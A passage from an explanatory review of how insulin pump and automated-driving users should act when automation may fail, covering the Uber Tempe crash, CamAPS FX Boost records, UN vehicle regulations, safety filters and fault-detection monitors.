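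| Blood ketones | Below 0.6 mmol/L | Raised, or rising between two tests |
| Infusion site | Dry, with the cannula in place | Wet, painful or bleeding, a smell of insulin, or a bent or loose cannula |
| Symptoms | None, or thirst | Nausea, vomiting, stomach pain or fast breathing |

Ketones take time to build up, so a normal ketone result early on doesn't rule out a failed infusion set. Illness can raise ketones and glucose even when the set works, and a fatty meal can keep glucose climbing for hours. A cannula can also be bent under the skin while the site looks normal.

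If the user is still unsure whether the infusion set has failed, replacing it is safer than injecting insulin, because replacement adds no large dose to the insulin already acting. A new set restores delivery if the old one had failed, and otherwise the user has wasted only a set and a few minutes. Once ketones are raised, replacing the set isn't enough by itself, because the body needs insulin without delay.

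### How strong the signs should be

People rarely know for certain whether the automation is failing, so they have to decide how strong the signs must be before they act. Someone who acts on weaker signs misses fewer real failures but intervenes more often when there is no need.

Let p be the probability that the system is failing, M the harm from missing a failure, and N the harm from a needless intervention. Acting is better than waiting if

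p × M > (1 − p) × N

If a missed failure does 20 times as much harm as a needless intervention, the user should intervene once the probability that the system has failed is above 1/21, or about 5%.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 high readings come from failed infusion sets. The table compares three rules for when to inject a correction by pen. It counts each needless injection as one unit of harm and each missed failure as 20.

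| Inject when | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless injections | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose is still rising after an hour | 19 | 1 | 294 | 314 |
| Glucose hasn't fallen two hours after a correction | 16 | 4 | 49 | 129 |
| Ketones reach 1.5 mmol/L | 10 | 10 | 5 | 205 |

The middle rule does the least harm. Switching from it to the first rule would catch three more failures but cause 245 more needless injections. That means 1.2% of the extra injections would be justified, well below the 5% threshold. Switching from the ketone rule to the middle one would add 50 injections, six of them (12%) justified. The first rule would be best if a missed failure did 100 times as much harm as a needless injection, and the ketone rule would be best if it did only five times as much.

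Users can do better by responding to weak signs with a check instead of a dose. Suppose everyone whose glucose is still rising after an hour tests ketones and inspects the set, and these checks are always right. If each check counts as a tenth of a unit of harm, the 313 checks add up to about 31 units. The one missed failure adds 20, for a total of 51. Real checks are less accurate, but they don't cause lows. A driver has less time, but can look up, put a foot over the brake or slow slightly before making an emergency stop.

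Uber's software braked in an emergency only under strict conditions, which could be safe only if the driver was ready to act on weaker signs of danger. Yet the NTSB notes that Uber expected drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. Uber had also seen an intervention lead to a crash, when a driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and hit a parked car, though that may well have been better than not intervening.

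After Herzberg's death, Uber removed the pause, let the brakes build up force faster, and kept Volvo's system on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show the same settings would have worked at 45 mph.

### Who gets the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and doesn't assign legal fault.

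Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

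The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Uber wrote the software, disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and, about five months before the crash, cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in under a year.

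Uber could also have expected drivers' attention to lapse. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her lawyer told the court that, with no second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including practice with pedestrians who crossed unexpectedly, and its policy banned phones. Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on another. If so, Uber bears more of the responsibility, but she still wasn't watching the road. The *Arizona State Law Journal* article asks whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation, but an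 attentive driver would have had seconds to react.

Both arguments can be right. Vasquez neglected a clear duty that she had the time and information to carry out, and Uber made that neglect more likely and more dangerous. Ngabonziza and colleagues go further and mistakenly blame her for a design decision that Uber made.

Pump users often have a better excuse. Someone asleep with a loose cannula has no clear warning, and the pump's record shows the insulin as delivered. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of trials, reports that investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets or to users who didn't follow instructions, not to the algorithm. That clears the algorithm of giving wrong doses, but the infusion set is part of the system too. A user who trusted a false delivery record is much less to blame than one who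 ignored a ketone warning.

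## Devices that limit or reshape what the user can do

Someone who thinks their pump is giving too little insulin needs a way to respond, because they are sometimes right, but they don't necessarily have to choose the dose. Some pumps let users ask for more insulin and leave the amount to the algorithm. One international rule for cars goes further and lets the automation ignore a driver who steers towards a collision.

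### Asking for insulin instead of ordering it

Boost, the CamAPS FX mode that raises automated delivery by about 35%, makes the algorithm calculate doses as if the user needed more insulin than usual. The glucose target stays the same, at 104 mg/dL unless the user has changed it. The algorithm recalculates every 8 to 12 minutes, so if glucose starts to fall quickly, it cuts the extra insulin along with the rest. Ease-off reduces delivery by raising the target, treating the body as more sensitive to insulin, and stopping delivery completely below 126 mg/dL. Boost is recommended for illness, growth spurts or premenstrual highs, and Ease-off for exercise or when a low seems likely.

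In the earlier formula for the total input, u = π(X) + u_ex, a manual correction is the separate human term u_ex. It stays the same size whatever glucose does next. With Boost there is no separate term:

u = π(X, 1.35 × usual need)

The user changes how the controller responds to the glucose reading, and the response still depends on the reading.

The person described earlier has a correction factor of 20 mg/dL per unit and background insulin of 1.9 units an hour. If the algorithm is already delivering three times the background rate at 300 mg/dL, or 5.6 units an hour, an hour of Boost adds about two units. If those units turn out to be unnecessary, the pump can compensate by withholding background insulin for about an hour. Compensating for an unnecessary nine-unit correction would take nearly five hours, and glucose would probably be low long before then.

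Ware and colleagues also point out that the effectiveness of a manual correction depends on its timing and on settings such as the correction factor, whereas Boost relies on what the algorithm has learned about the user's recent insulin needs.

Boost is too weak for some emergencies. Ware and colleagues recommend it for mild illness only when there are no significant ketones. Boost also can't help if the infusion set has failed.

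### What the Boost records show

*Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12 months of records from 7,464 CamAPS FX users, with a median of 89 days of data per user. The typical user switched on Boost 4.3 times a week for about 65 minutes, and Ease-off 2.4 times a week for about 82 minutes. Parents of children under seven used both most often.

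| | Boost on | Ease-off on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose at the start | 229 mg/dL | 114 mg/dL | – |
| Mean glucose during the period | 228 mg/dL | 127 mg/dL | 151 mg/dL |
| Median time below 70 mg/dL | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Mean time above 180 mg/dL | 72% | 15% | 25% |

These figures reflect the fact that people switch on Boost when glucose is high and Ease-off when they expect it to drop. They don't show that extra insulin prevents lows or that less insulin causes them. Glucose would have to fall very fast, by more than 2.4 mg/dL per minute, to go from 229 to below 70 mg/dL within a 65-minute Boost. Boost also switches off when glucose reaches the target, and much of its insulin acts after that, so a low caused by Boost would usually appear in the last column of the table.

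If every Boost led to a 15-minute low, 4.3 Boosts a week would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the time users spend below 70 mg/dL. That increase would be hard to spot because users already differ by more than that, with the middle half ranging from 1.2% to 3.4%.

The whole-day comparison by Ware and colleagues is better on this point because it included most of the lows that followed a Boost. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference in time below 70 mg/dL runs from 0.28 percentage points less on Boost days to 0.07 points more. The upper limit would be a negligible increase of about one minute a day. But average glucose was also about 15 mg/dL higher on Boost days, and time above 300 mg/dL was 2.4% instead of 1.0%. Without Boost, those days might have had fewer lows than usual, or more if people had taken manual corrections instead.

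Neither study compared Boost with manual corrections at similar glucose levels, which is the comparison a user whose glucose stays high needs. The mechanism suggests that Boost would be safer. Both studies come from the Cambridge group that developed the algorithm.

Royston and colleagues also looked at severe events reported to the manufacturer from all 15 countries where the system is sold. One episode of severe low blood sugar happened while Boost was on, shortly after the user had manually taken too large a correction dose. The researchers reasonably don't attribute it to Boost, but the case shows a limit of the design. As long as users can also order insulin directly, Boost can add more insulin on top of a mistaken manual dose. One case of ketoacidosis happened during Ease-off, and the researchers attribute it to a failed infusion set.

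### Dose limits and automatic corrections

Most pumps have older and simpler limits. The dose calculator subtracts insulin on board, but its result is only a suggestion, so a user can order nine units even when the calculated correction is zero.

A maximum dose is harder to ignore, but a single limit for all doses doesn't help much because it has to allow the largest meal dose a person needs. For the person in the worked example, that is at least 18 units, so the limit wouldn't block a needless correction of nine units.

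A separate limit on corrections works better. Ngabonziza and colleagues' research system limited each correction to two units, so the pump could make up for an entirely needless one by withholding about an hour of background insulin. Users can get round such a limit by ordering several corrections in a row or by entering a meal they aren't eating. A limit on all the insulin ordered within, say, three hours would stop both, but it would also stop someone who had a second helping of pasta from ordering insulin for it.

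Automatic corrections leave the user free to act but give them less reason to. A high reading looks less like a failure if the screen shows that the pump has just given a correction. If the screen doesn't show this clearly, the user may duplicate the dose.

According to Rimon, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancements in Insulin Pumps*, the first pumps that worked with sensors left the decision to the user, shutting off insulin only when glucose was low and the user didn't respond to the warning. This protects someone who is asleep, but not someone who is awake and reacts in the wrong way.

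### Pumps that need no meal entry

A fully closed-loop system would calculate every dose itself, including those for meals. Users would not enter meals, so they could neither forget to enter one nor enter a phantom meal. In July 2024, Rimon and colleagues described such a system as a goal researchers were still pursuing.

The main difficulty is the delay before insulin acts. If the user doesn't enter a meal, the algorithm can respond only once the sensor shows glucose rising, and the insulin then takes an hour or more to reach full effect. Suppose the person in the example eats 100 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose of 120 mg/dL and absorbs half of it before the insulin has much effect. Each gram raises glucose by about 3.6 mg/dL, so the 50 grams absorbed raise it by about 180, to 300 mg/dL.

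That is the same reading that led the simulated patient to take nine units. A fully closed-loop pump could therefore produce more of the highs that tempt people to correct, just after the algorithm has delivered a lot of insulin. If the pump still had a button for manual corrections, those corrections would be more dangerous than on a pump whose user had dosed before eating. Without the button, the user would need an insulin pen when the algorithm really had given too little.

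Faster insulin would reduce the problem, and so would a second hormone that could raise glucose after an overdose. Rimon and colleagues report that hybrid systems using glucagon or amylin as well as insulin have had varying success. Glucagon raises glucose, while amylin slows the emptying of the stomach, which gives the insulin time to act. Exercise would remain difficult to manage with insulin alone, because stopping delivery may be too late to help by the time the sensor shows glucose falling.

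### When a car may ignore its driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed without constant supervision. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows them to operate at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

Drivers can generally take over from the system and, according to the introduction, can do so "at any time". They can override it by braking harder than the system or by steering with more than a threshold force and duration. That threshold has to vary with whether the driver is paying attention, which the system judges from signs such as whether they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

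Under an exception in paragraph 6.3.6, the effect of the driver's input on any control "may be reduced or suppressed" if the system has detected "an imminent collision risk due to this driver input". A related paragraph lets the system delay switching itself off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk has passed.

The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid, so the system can intervene much earlier against a swerve than against a drift. Suppose another car is alongside at the same speed, 1.5 metres away. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 1.3 seconds to drop back 4.5 metres and clear it. By the earlier steering formula, a driver at 100 km/h who turns the steering wheel by 15 degrees would hit the other car in about 0.8 seconds, so the risk is imminent as soon as the car responds. A driver who drifts sideways at 0.3 metres per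 second would take five seconds to hit it, and the exception wouldn't apply until the gap had shrunk to about 40 centimetres.

This regulation comes closer than any other current rule to addressing the Mountain View collision. Waymo said that its system was tracking the motorcyclist when the driver steered towards him, and braking would not have got the van out of his way. But the regulation would not have covered a test van on an ordinary Californian road, and the United States is not a party to the agreement behind it.

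The United Nations text also requires the automation to meet the standard that the Waymo driver failed to meet. In an emergency, the system may cross a lane marking only if it has enough information about what is in front, beside and behind. Crossing must be at least as safe as braking and must not cause a collision with anyone else.

Paragraph 6.3.6 permits suppression but doesn't require it. Two approved cars could therefore respond differently to the same swerve, and a driver used to one might be surprised by the other.

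### Driver assistance and emergency braking

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, such as combined steering and speed control, in cars that the driver has to supervise. Its original 2024 text, available on EUR-Lex, gives the driver priority. The driver must be able to override the system at any time, and overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The text makes no general exception for a driver who steers towards another vehicle.

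The regulation does treat a request differently from a command. The system may start a lane change the driver asks for only if the change is safe and it detects no risk of collision, but the car turns when the driver turns the steering wheel. Boost and a manual correction differ in much the same way. This suggests that a driver who wants to move over in a hurry is safer asking the system, if there is time.

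Regulation 171 requires every car with this kind of driver assistance to have automatic emergency braking, a separate system that the assistance must not switch off or suppress. In Uber's test car, Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, an arrangement this rule forbids. But emergency braking mostly makes up for a driver who does too little. It can slow a car swerving into the next lane, but it doesn't steer the car back.

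The most radical limit is to remove the controls, so that nobody in the car can grab the wheel. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they don't cover driver assistance, and that a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Someone may still have to move a car without controls when it gets stuck, and Tesla's crash reports show that remote operators can do this badly.

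### An experiment with racing drivers

A safety filter is software that checks a driver's commands and changes any that would lead to a crash. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested two such filters on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. The participants drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower Mazda.

Both filters use the same estimate of safety, which is based on the car's margin. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever is smaller, and a negative margin means the car has left the track or hit something. For each situation x, the software estimates V(x), the smallest margin the car would have from then on if it always followed the safest command. It also estimates Q(x, u), the smallest margin if the car first carried out command u and then always followed the safest command.

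The simpler filter does nothing until V(x) reaches zero, when the car is about to lose its last way out. It then ignores the driver and gives the safest command. The new filter acts earlier and changes less. It picks the command closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 × V(x)

Suppose V is 2 metres and the driver's command would reduce it to 1 metre. The filter then searches for the nearest command that keeps V at 1.4 metres or more. It repeats this check 30 times a second. In theory, the margin could shrink from 2 metres to about 6 centimetres in a third of a second without reaching zero, so the driver can still race close to the limit.

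Each person drove for five minutes alone, then ten minutes with one of the filters or with none, then five minutes alone again. The researchers told everyone they might get help in the middle session. Arrows on the screen showed when a filter was changing the steering, throttle or brakes, and by how much.

Drivers with the new filter almost never crashed or left the track, and did so significantly less often than drivers without help. They did about as well as drivers with the simpler filter, but felt more in control and found the drive smoother. The new filter intervened more often than the simpler one (30% of the time, compared with 20%) but changed commands less (by an average of 0.184 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.305).

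Collisions with the other car are the most relevant result for out-of-context interventions. The new filter reduced them, but not by a statistically significant amount. Oh and colleagues suggest this is partly because they didn't train the software against an opponent that was trying to cause a crash. They also note that drivers who overtook in odd places often ran off the track before they could hit anyone. Most of the mistakes the filter corrected probably came from novices braking too late for a bend, not from frightened people swerving away from something.

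The mathematical guarantee also depends on V and Q being right, and the researchers could only approximate them with neural networks trained for three weeks. When they let the filter search all possible commands, safety was unsatisfactory. They got good results only by restricting it to commands between the driver's own and the safest one. Drivers who had practised with a filter were slightly slower after it was switched off than those who had practised without help. This difference wasn't significant either, but it may mean they had come to rely on the filter.

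A filter that changes commands as little as possible will keep as much of a mistaken command as its safety limit allows. Suppose a pump reduced manual doses only enough to keep forecast glucose above 70 mg/dL. If the forecast assumed three hours without background insulin, the pump would allow about eight of the nine needless units the person orders. If glucose instead reached its lowest point after two hours, those eight units would take it to about 35 mg/dL. A filter for insulin would therefore need a much larger safety margin than one for racing, or would also have to check whether the dose is needed.

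### When the device is wrong

An objection to all these designs is that a device that overrules its user is dangerous when its sensors are wrong. The racing experiment didn't test this, because the filter got both cars' positions directly from the simulator. Boost is also vulnerable to sensor error. If the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high, Boost stays on until the display shows 104, when true glucose is 54.

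False alarms make up a larger share of the overruled commands than the sensor's accuracy suggests, though they may be rare enough to accept. In an invented example, drivers steer towards an occupied lane in one of every 1,000 lane changes, and the sensors wrongly report an empty lane as occupied in one of every 10,000. In a million lane changes, the car rightly stops 1,000 drivers and wrongly stops 100, so about 9% of the drivers it overrules were right.

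Most of those 100 would stay in their lane for a few more seconds. If one of them was trying to escape a hazard, that driver would be stuck in its path, while up to 1,000 others would be spared a collision. This apparent benefit assumes that faults are spread evenly and are unrelated to emergencies. Heavy rain can disrupt sensors and cause emergencies at the same time, and a fault like the misdirected radar in Paccar's trucks would repeatedly affect the same driver.

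Regulators rely partly on the device to detect its own faults. Regulation 171 requires driver assistance systems to detect problems such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, stop assisting safely and alert the driver. Regulation 157 lets manufacturers handle overrides differently after a severe failure, provided that they declare how and an independent technical service assesses it. Fault detection helps when mud covers a camera, but not when a sensor gives plausible but false readings, as the recalled glucose sensors did.

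Another reply is to leave the user a way around the device. A pump user whose infusion set has failed can inject insulin with a pen, whatever the pump shows. This makes strict limits on manual pump doses easier to defend, as long as users carry a pen and know when to use it. There is also time to check a pump dose with the user before delivering it. The pump could hold a large correction for a minute, show how much insulin is still active and suggest a finger-prick or ketone test.

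A driver has no second steering wheel and no time to answer questions. The car could make the steering wheel harder to turn but still let a determined driver override it. However, a weakened swerve may be worse than a full one or none, because it can leave the car across two lanes. It would be safer to suppress only steering and always let the driver brake. Paragraph 6.3.6 is broader, since it applies to any control.

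Even perfect sensors would not remove the objection entirely. Under the paragraph, the test is whether the driver's input creates a risk of collision, even if that collision would be the lesser evil. A driver who meets a car coming the wrong way may be right to swerve into a vehicle in the next lane, because a sideswipe at similar speeds is usually much milder than a head-on crash. The regulation requires the system to have a strategy for oncoming vehicles in its lane, and barriers make them rare on the roads it covers. They are more common on ordinary roads, where a rule that let the car suppress steering would need to account for which crash would be worse.

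## Controllers and monitors that include the user in the model

A dose limit or a steering filter acts only after the user has given a command. Some researchers instead try to predict what the user will do and design the automation accordingly. Others try to detect the hidden faults that mislead users. They have tested these designs mostly in simulation.

### Controllers that warn before a handover

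When Maity and colleagues remarked that users apply advice out of context, they were criticising an approach to design that dates from 2014. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) describe a controller that works mostly by itself and occasionally hands over to a person. An advisory program tells the person when to take over. The system has to meet four requirements:

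- The program decides whether to call the human from past and present information, not from predictions.
- It calls the human as little as possible.
- It gives at least T time steps of warning before the system could reach an unsafe state.
- The automation works correctly until the warning and for T − 1 steps after it.

The design software models the problem as a game in which everything outside the controller makes the worst possible moves. If the controller can always win, it doesn't need a human. Otherwise, the software maps the sequences of moves that lead to failure. It then looks for the set of moves with the lowest total penalty that it would have to rule out to make failure impossible, and the advisory program watches for those moves. Moves that would trigger very early warnings carry a higher penalty, because the danger may never materialise and the human has to drive for longer.

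In one example, a car on a small grid has to keep a second car in view, while a third car can cut in and block the view. When set to give one step of warning, the software found three combinations of moves by the other cars that should trigger a handover.

Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so a few time steps of notice might be enough in a car. A pump that acts every five minutes would need T = 24 to give two hours' notice. Almost any meal could lead to high glucose within two hours, so the user would probably get many warnings.

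The design assumes almost nothing about the driver, who in the mathematical model may respond to any situation in any way. Li and colleagues left more realistic driver models for later work. The driver can take over at any time, for example by pressing a pedal, and the driver's commands then replace the automation's, so the guarantee ends when the driver takes control. The system could meet all four requirements and still let a driver swerve into a motorcyclist, because the second requirement limits only the car's requests, not the driver's decisions to step in.

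Li and colleagues considered it unsafe to let automation override a person, since designers can't fully model the surroundings. But *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that calling on a human may be an option only in specific settings. A sleeping pump user, for example, isn't available.

### A controller that predicts the user's doses

Banerjee and colleagues assume much more about the user. They learned a model of how people eat and dose from the records of 20 real Control-IQ users, then built an insulin controller around it in four steps:

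1. A Markov chain, a model in which the next event depends only on the current one, predicts whether the next meal will be small, medium or large. Its probabilities come from counting. If someone ate a large meal after 20 of 100 medium ones, the chance of a large meal after a medium one is 20%.
2. Fuzzy rules predict the dose from average glucose, insulin on board and carbohydrate. A rule might be "if glucose is high and little insulin is on board, take a large dose". "High" can be partly true, so a reading between normal and high gives a dose in between.
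3. The software finds the meals that the chain makes sufficiently likely, then all the doses that the rules could produce in response. It deliberately overestimates this set so as not to miss any.
4. A neural network searches for a controller and a barrier function, which is meant to certify that the controller is safe for every dose in the set.

The barrier function V(X) gives each state of the body a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. It works like height in a valley. If every path from a contour line leads downhill, nothing inside the line can get out. With the user's dose included, the condition is

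L_f V(X) + L_g V(X) × (π(X) + u_ex) + λV(X) < 0

The first term is the rate at which V would change without any insulin input. The second is the effect of the insulin that the controller and the user add. Their sum is the rate at which V changes, so V must fall at a rate of more than λV, where λ is a positive number.

Suppose, as a simplification, that V is the squared distance from 120 mg/dL and that the controller closes 1% of the gap every minute. The user takes a correction dose that lowers glucose by an additional 0.5 mg/dL a minute. At 150 mg/dL, the dose speeds up the return to the target, and the condition holds. At 90 mg/dL, the controller raises glucose by only 0.3 mg/dL a minute, so the dose moves glucose further from the target and the condition fails. Unlike a fixed dose limit, this test can accept a dose in one situation and reject the same dose in another.

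However, the test can use only what the body model tracks, and this model does not separately track insulin that is still under the skin. Most of a recent dose is still there when someone takes another on top of it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The probability p sets how common an action must be for the design to take it into account. Banerjee and colleagues used p = 0.95. *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers* (Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta, 2025) applies the method to car braking as well as insulin. It also states the main theorem, that the controller stays safe with a probability of at least p if the user's actions fall within the set that is likely at level p under the model.

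This guarantee doesn't cover rare actions, which may be the most dangerous. A user who normally corrects high blood sugar with two units of insulin might take nine after a frustrating evening, or for the first time enter a meal they haven't eaten. A lower p would include more such actions, but the search might then find no barrier function.

The model also has trouble representing unusual doses, because the chain covers only meal sizes and the fuzzy rules learn how the user typically responds. Banerjee and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.45 units in the predicted doses, but a model that predicted 399 doses perfectly and missed the 400th by nine units would have the same error. The meal model may not fit well either. They write that its simulated meal sizes matched the real ones, with p = 0.041 (a p-value, unrelated to the p above), but in the usual tests a value that low indicates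 a mismatch.

Even for likely actions, if a 95% guarantee applies at every moment, the body could be outside the safe set for up to 5% of the time on average, or 72 minutes a day.

The proof also assumes that the neural network has found a valid barrier function. Training pushes the network towards meeting the condition on example data, but Banerjee and colleagues don't describe a check that the condition holds for every state between those examples. The racing filter had a similar weakness.

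The difficulty is more basic in a car, because the controller's term π(X) drops out of the condition when the driver takes over completely. The remaining terms depend on the car, the road and the driver, so no choice of controller can make the condition hold.

### Results in five simulated people

Banerjee and colleagues compared their controller with two common types in five simulated people. A PID controller sets the insulin dose from the current gap between glucose and its target, the accumulated gap and the gap's rate of change. A predictive controller forecasts glucose and chooses the doses with the best predicted result.

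| Share of time | PID | Standard predictive | Designed around the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 68.2% | 81.2% | 81% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 27.4% | 11.9% | 16% |

Compared with the standard predictive controller, the new one cut time below 70 mg/dL by about 55 minutes a day and added about an hour above 180. Most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off, especially since the lows below 54 disappeared. But an extra hour of high glucose gives a real user more reason to take a correction dose manually.

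The new design reduced lows by clearly more than the variation between the simulated people when compared with the predictive controller, but not when compared with PID. The predictive controller was also a weak baseline. In the studies of the Cambridge system described earlier, real users typically spent 2% to 3% of the time below 70 mg/dL, less than half as much as the simulated people did with the predictive controller. The new design may therefore only do about as well as existing pumps, although the simulated people may have had harder meals.

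Banerjee and colleagues say their controller is the only one that meets the safety requirements under human inputs. Yet it let glucose fall below their own limit of 70 mg/dL for about 43 minutes a day. That is compatible with a 95% guarantee, but many people would expect more from a "safety certificate". The user model was based on real people, but none of them used the controller.

### Monitors that notice a change in the body

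Other methods leave the controller unchanged and check whether the body or the car still responds as it should. Suppose the person from the earlier correction example eats 20 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose of 120 mg/dL and takes 3.6 units of insulin, which should cancel out the meal. If the cartridge delivers only 20% of the dose, glucose rises to about 178 mg/dL, just inside the usual range. That is only about 14 mg/dL lower than it would have been without insulin, so each of the 3.6 logged units seems to have lowered glucose by 4 mg/dL instead of 20. A monitor that estimates this effect could detect the fault while glucose is still in the usual range.

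Maity and colleagues monitor seven coefficients in a model of the body, such as the rate at which insulin leaves the blood. A neural network with the same structure as the model's equations estimates the coefficients from glucose, insulin and meal data. The monitor estimates them again during use and calculates a score from the largest proportional change. It raises an alarm if the score leaves the range set by fault-free runs.

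The alarm went off in all ten simulated runs with the cartridge fault, five of which included a phantom meal. These runs scored between 0.27 and 0.58, compared with an upper limit of about 0.04. *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* reports that a monitor checking outputs such as glucose, instead of the coefficients, caught none of the ten. The coefficient method also detected 9 of 10 simulated aircraft faults, in which a sensor misreported the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and all 11 runs of a car that braked too gently because of a software bug.

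In the five alarms with phantom meals (false food entries), it is unclear whether the monitor detected the phantom meal or the cartridge fault. A phantom meal should shift the coefficients even if the cartridge is healthy, and no run had a phantom meal alone.

It is also unclear how early the alarm came in the cartridge runs. A monitor can't detect missing insulin until the insulin should have started working, which takes at least 10 to 15 minutes. In the run with the fastest release, the held-back insulin entered the body after 50 minutes, so the user would have had at best little more than half an hour of warning.

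### Whether the alarms would be believable

Maity and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. They used their six fault-free test runs to set the alarm limits. The limits match the lowest and highest of the six scores, each widened by 0.0048, so none of those runs could have set off an alarm. A similar seventh run would have a 2-in-7 chance of scoring above or below all six. Without the small widening, one would therefore expect false alarms in about 29% of fault-free runs.

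A higher limit would help, and at 0.2 the monitor would still have caught all ten cartridge faults. But real bodies change far more than the simulated one did. Someone with a fever who needs 35% more insulin, the amount that Boost adds, gets about 26% less effect from each unit. This alone could give a score of about 0.25, almost the same as the lowest score from a cartridge fault.

*Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* reports a "positive predictive value" of 100% for the insulin and car tests, but this figure is the share of faults the monitor caught. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, which depends on how often the monitor goes off when nothing is wrong. The paper's justification for counting only detected faults is that they matter far more than other measures. That might be reasonable if false alarms were rare. If a fault occurred once in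 two years and the monitor gave a false alarm on 1% of days, the user would get about seven false alarms for each real one and might well start to ignore them.

*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives more weight to false alarms. It defines an unknown unknown as a situation that developers never tested, in which the readings look normal as a group but the relationships between them have changed, as in the cartridge fault. The paper introduces eight benchmarks for such cases and finds that existing methods do badly on them under realistic scoring.

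One practice they criticise is point adjustment, which counts every moment of a fault as detected if the detector flags any of them. A made-up example shows how much this can inflate a score. A detector flags 3% of moments at random in a test of 10,000 moments, including ten faults of 100 moments each.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault moments detected | 3% | 95% |
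| Share of flagged moments that are real faults | 10% | 78% |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 5% | 86% |

Researchers also sometimes choose the alarm threshold using the correct answers for the test data, which users of a real device wouldn't have. Banerjee and Gupta found that with both practices, even simple, untrained methods could match or beat established ones. Their own method, SPIE-AD, estimates a system's equations and checks for changes, much as the cartridge monitor does. They report that without either practice, it outperformed the alternatives on all eight benchmarks and on six other real-world data sets.

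Some of this evidence may come from patients. An unofficial online summary of *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* lists six of the eight benchmarks as simulated and two as real, including one real benchmark from blocked tubing on Medtronic pumps. It gives SPIE-AD an F1 score of 91.5% on the simulated cartridge fault and 70% on the real blockages. If these figures are right, the method works on real pumps but makes many errors. For example, it would score 70% if three in ten of its alarms were false and it missed three in ten faults.

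### Monitors that check each command against rules

Zhou and colleagues put their monitor between the controller and the pump. The monitor uses the twelve rules described earlier to check each command against glucose, insulin on board and the direction each is moving. If a command breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it, stopping insulin when the danger is low glucose and ordering more when the danger is high glucose.

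The researchers tested it on 20 virtual patients in two simulators, one of which uses models derived from ten real adults. They ran 8,820 simulations on each simulator. Each run lasted about 12 hours and included a fault injected into the controller, such as a frozen value or a maximum dose. Without a monitor, 34% of the runs on one simulator and 39% on the other became hazardous.

The monitor gave about two hours' warning on average, at least 1.6 hours more than a monitor that forecasts glucose or one that uses general medical guidelines. The machine-learning monitors warned about 40 minutes earlier still, but raised more false alarms. When the researchers let four of the monitors change the commands in the same way, the rules prevented the most hazards and caused the fewest new ones:

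| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with personal thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Glucose forecast | 4.3% | 123 |

The monitor failed to prevent nearly half of the hazards, even with two hours' warning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the system having only an insulin pump, which can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

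The reported rate of false alarms depends heavily on whether samples or runs are counted. The monitor was wrong about at most 1% of the safe five-minute samples, but it gave at least one false alarm in 12% of the safe runs on one simulator and 10% on the other. At that rate, a user would get a false alarm every four or five days. False alarms might be rarer in real use, because all of these runs contained a fault, even if it did no harm.

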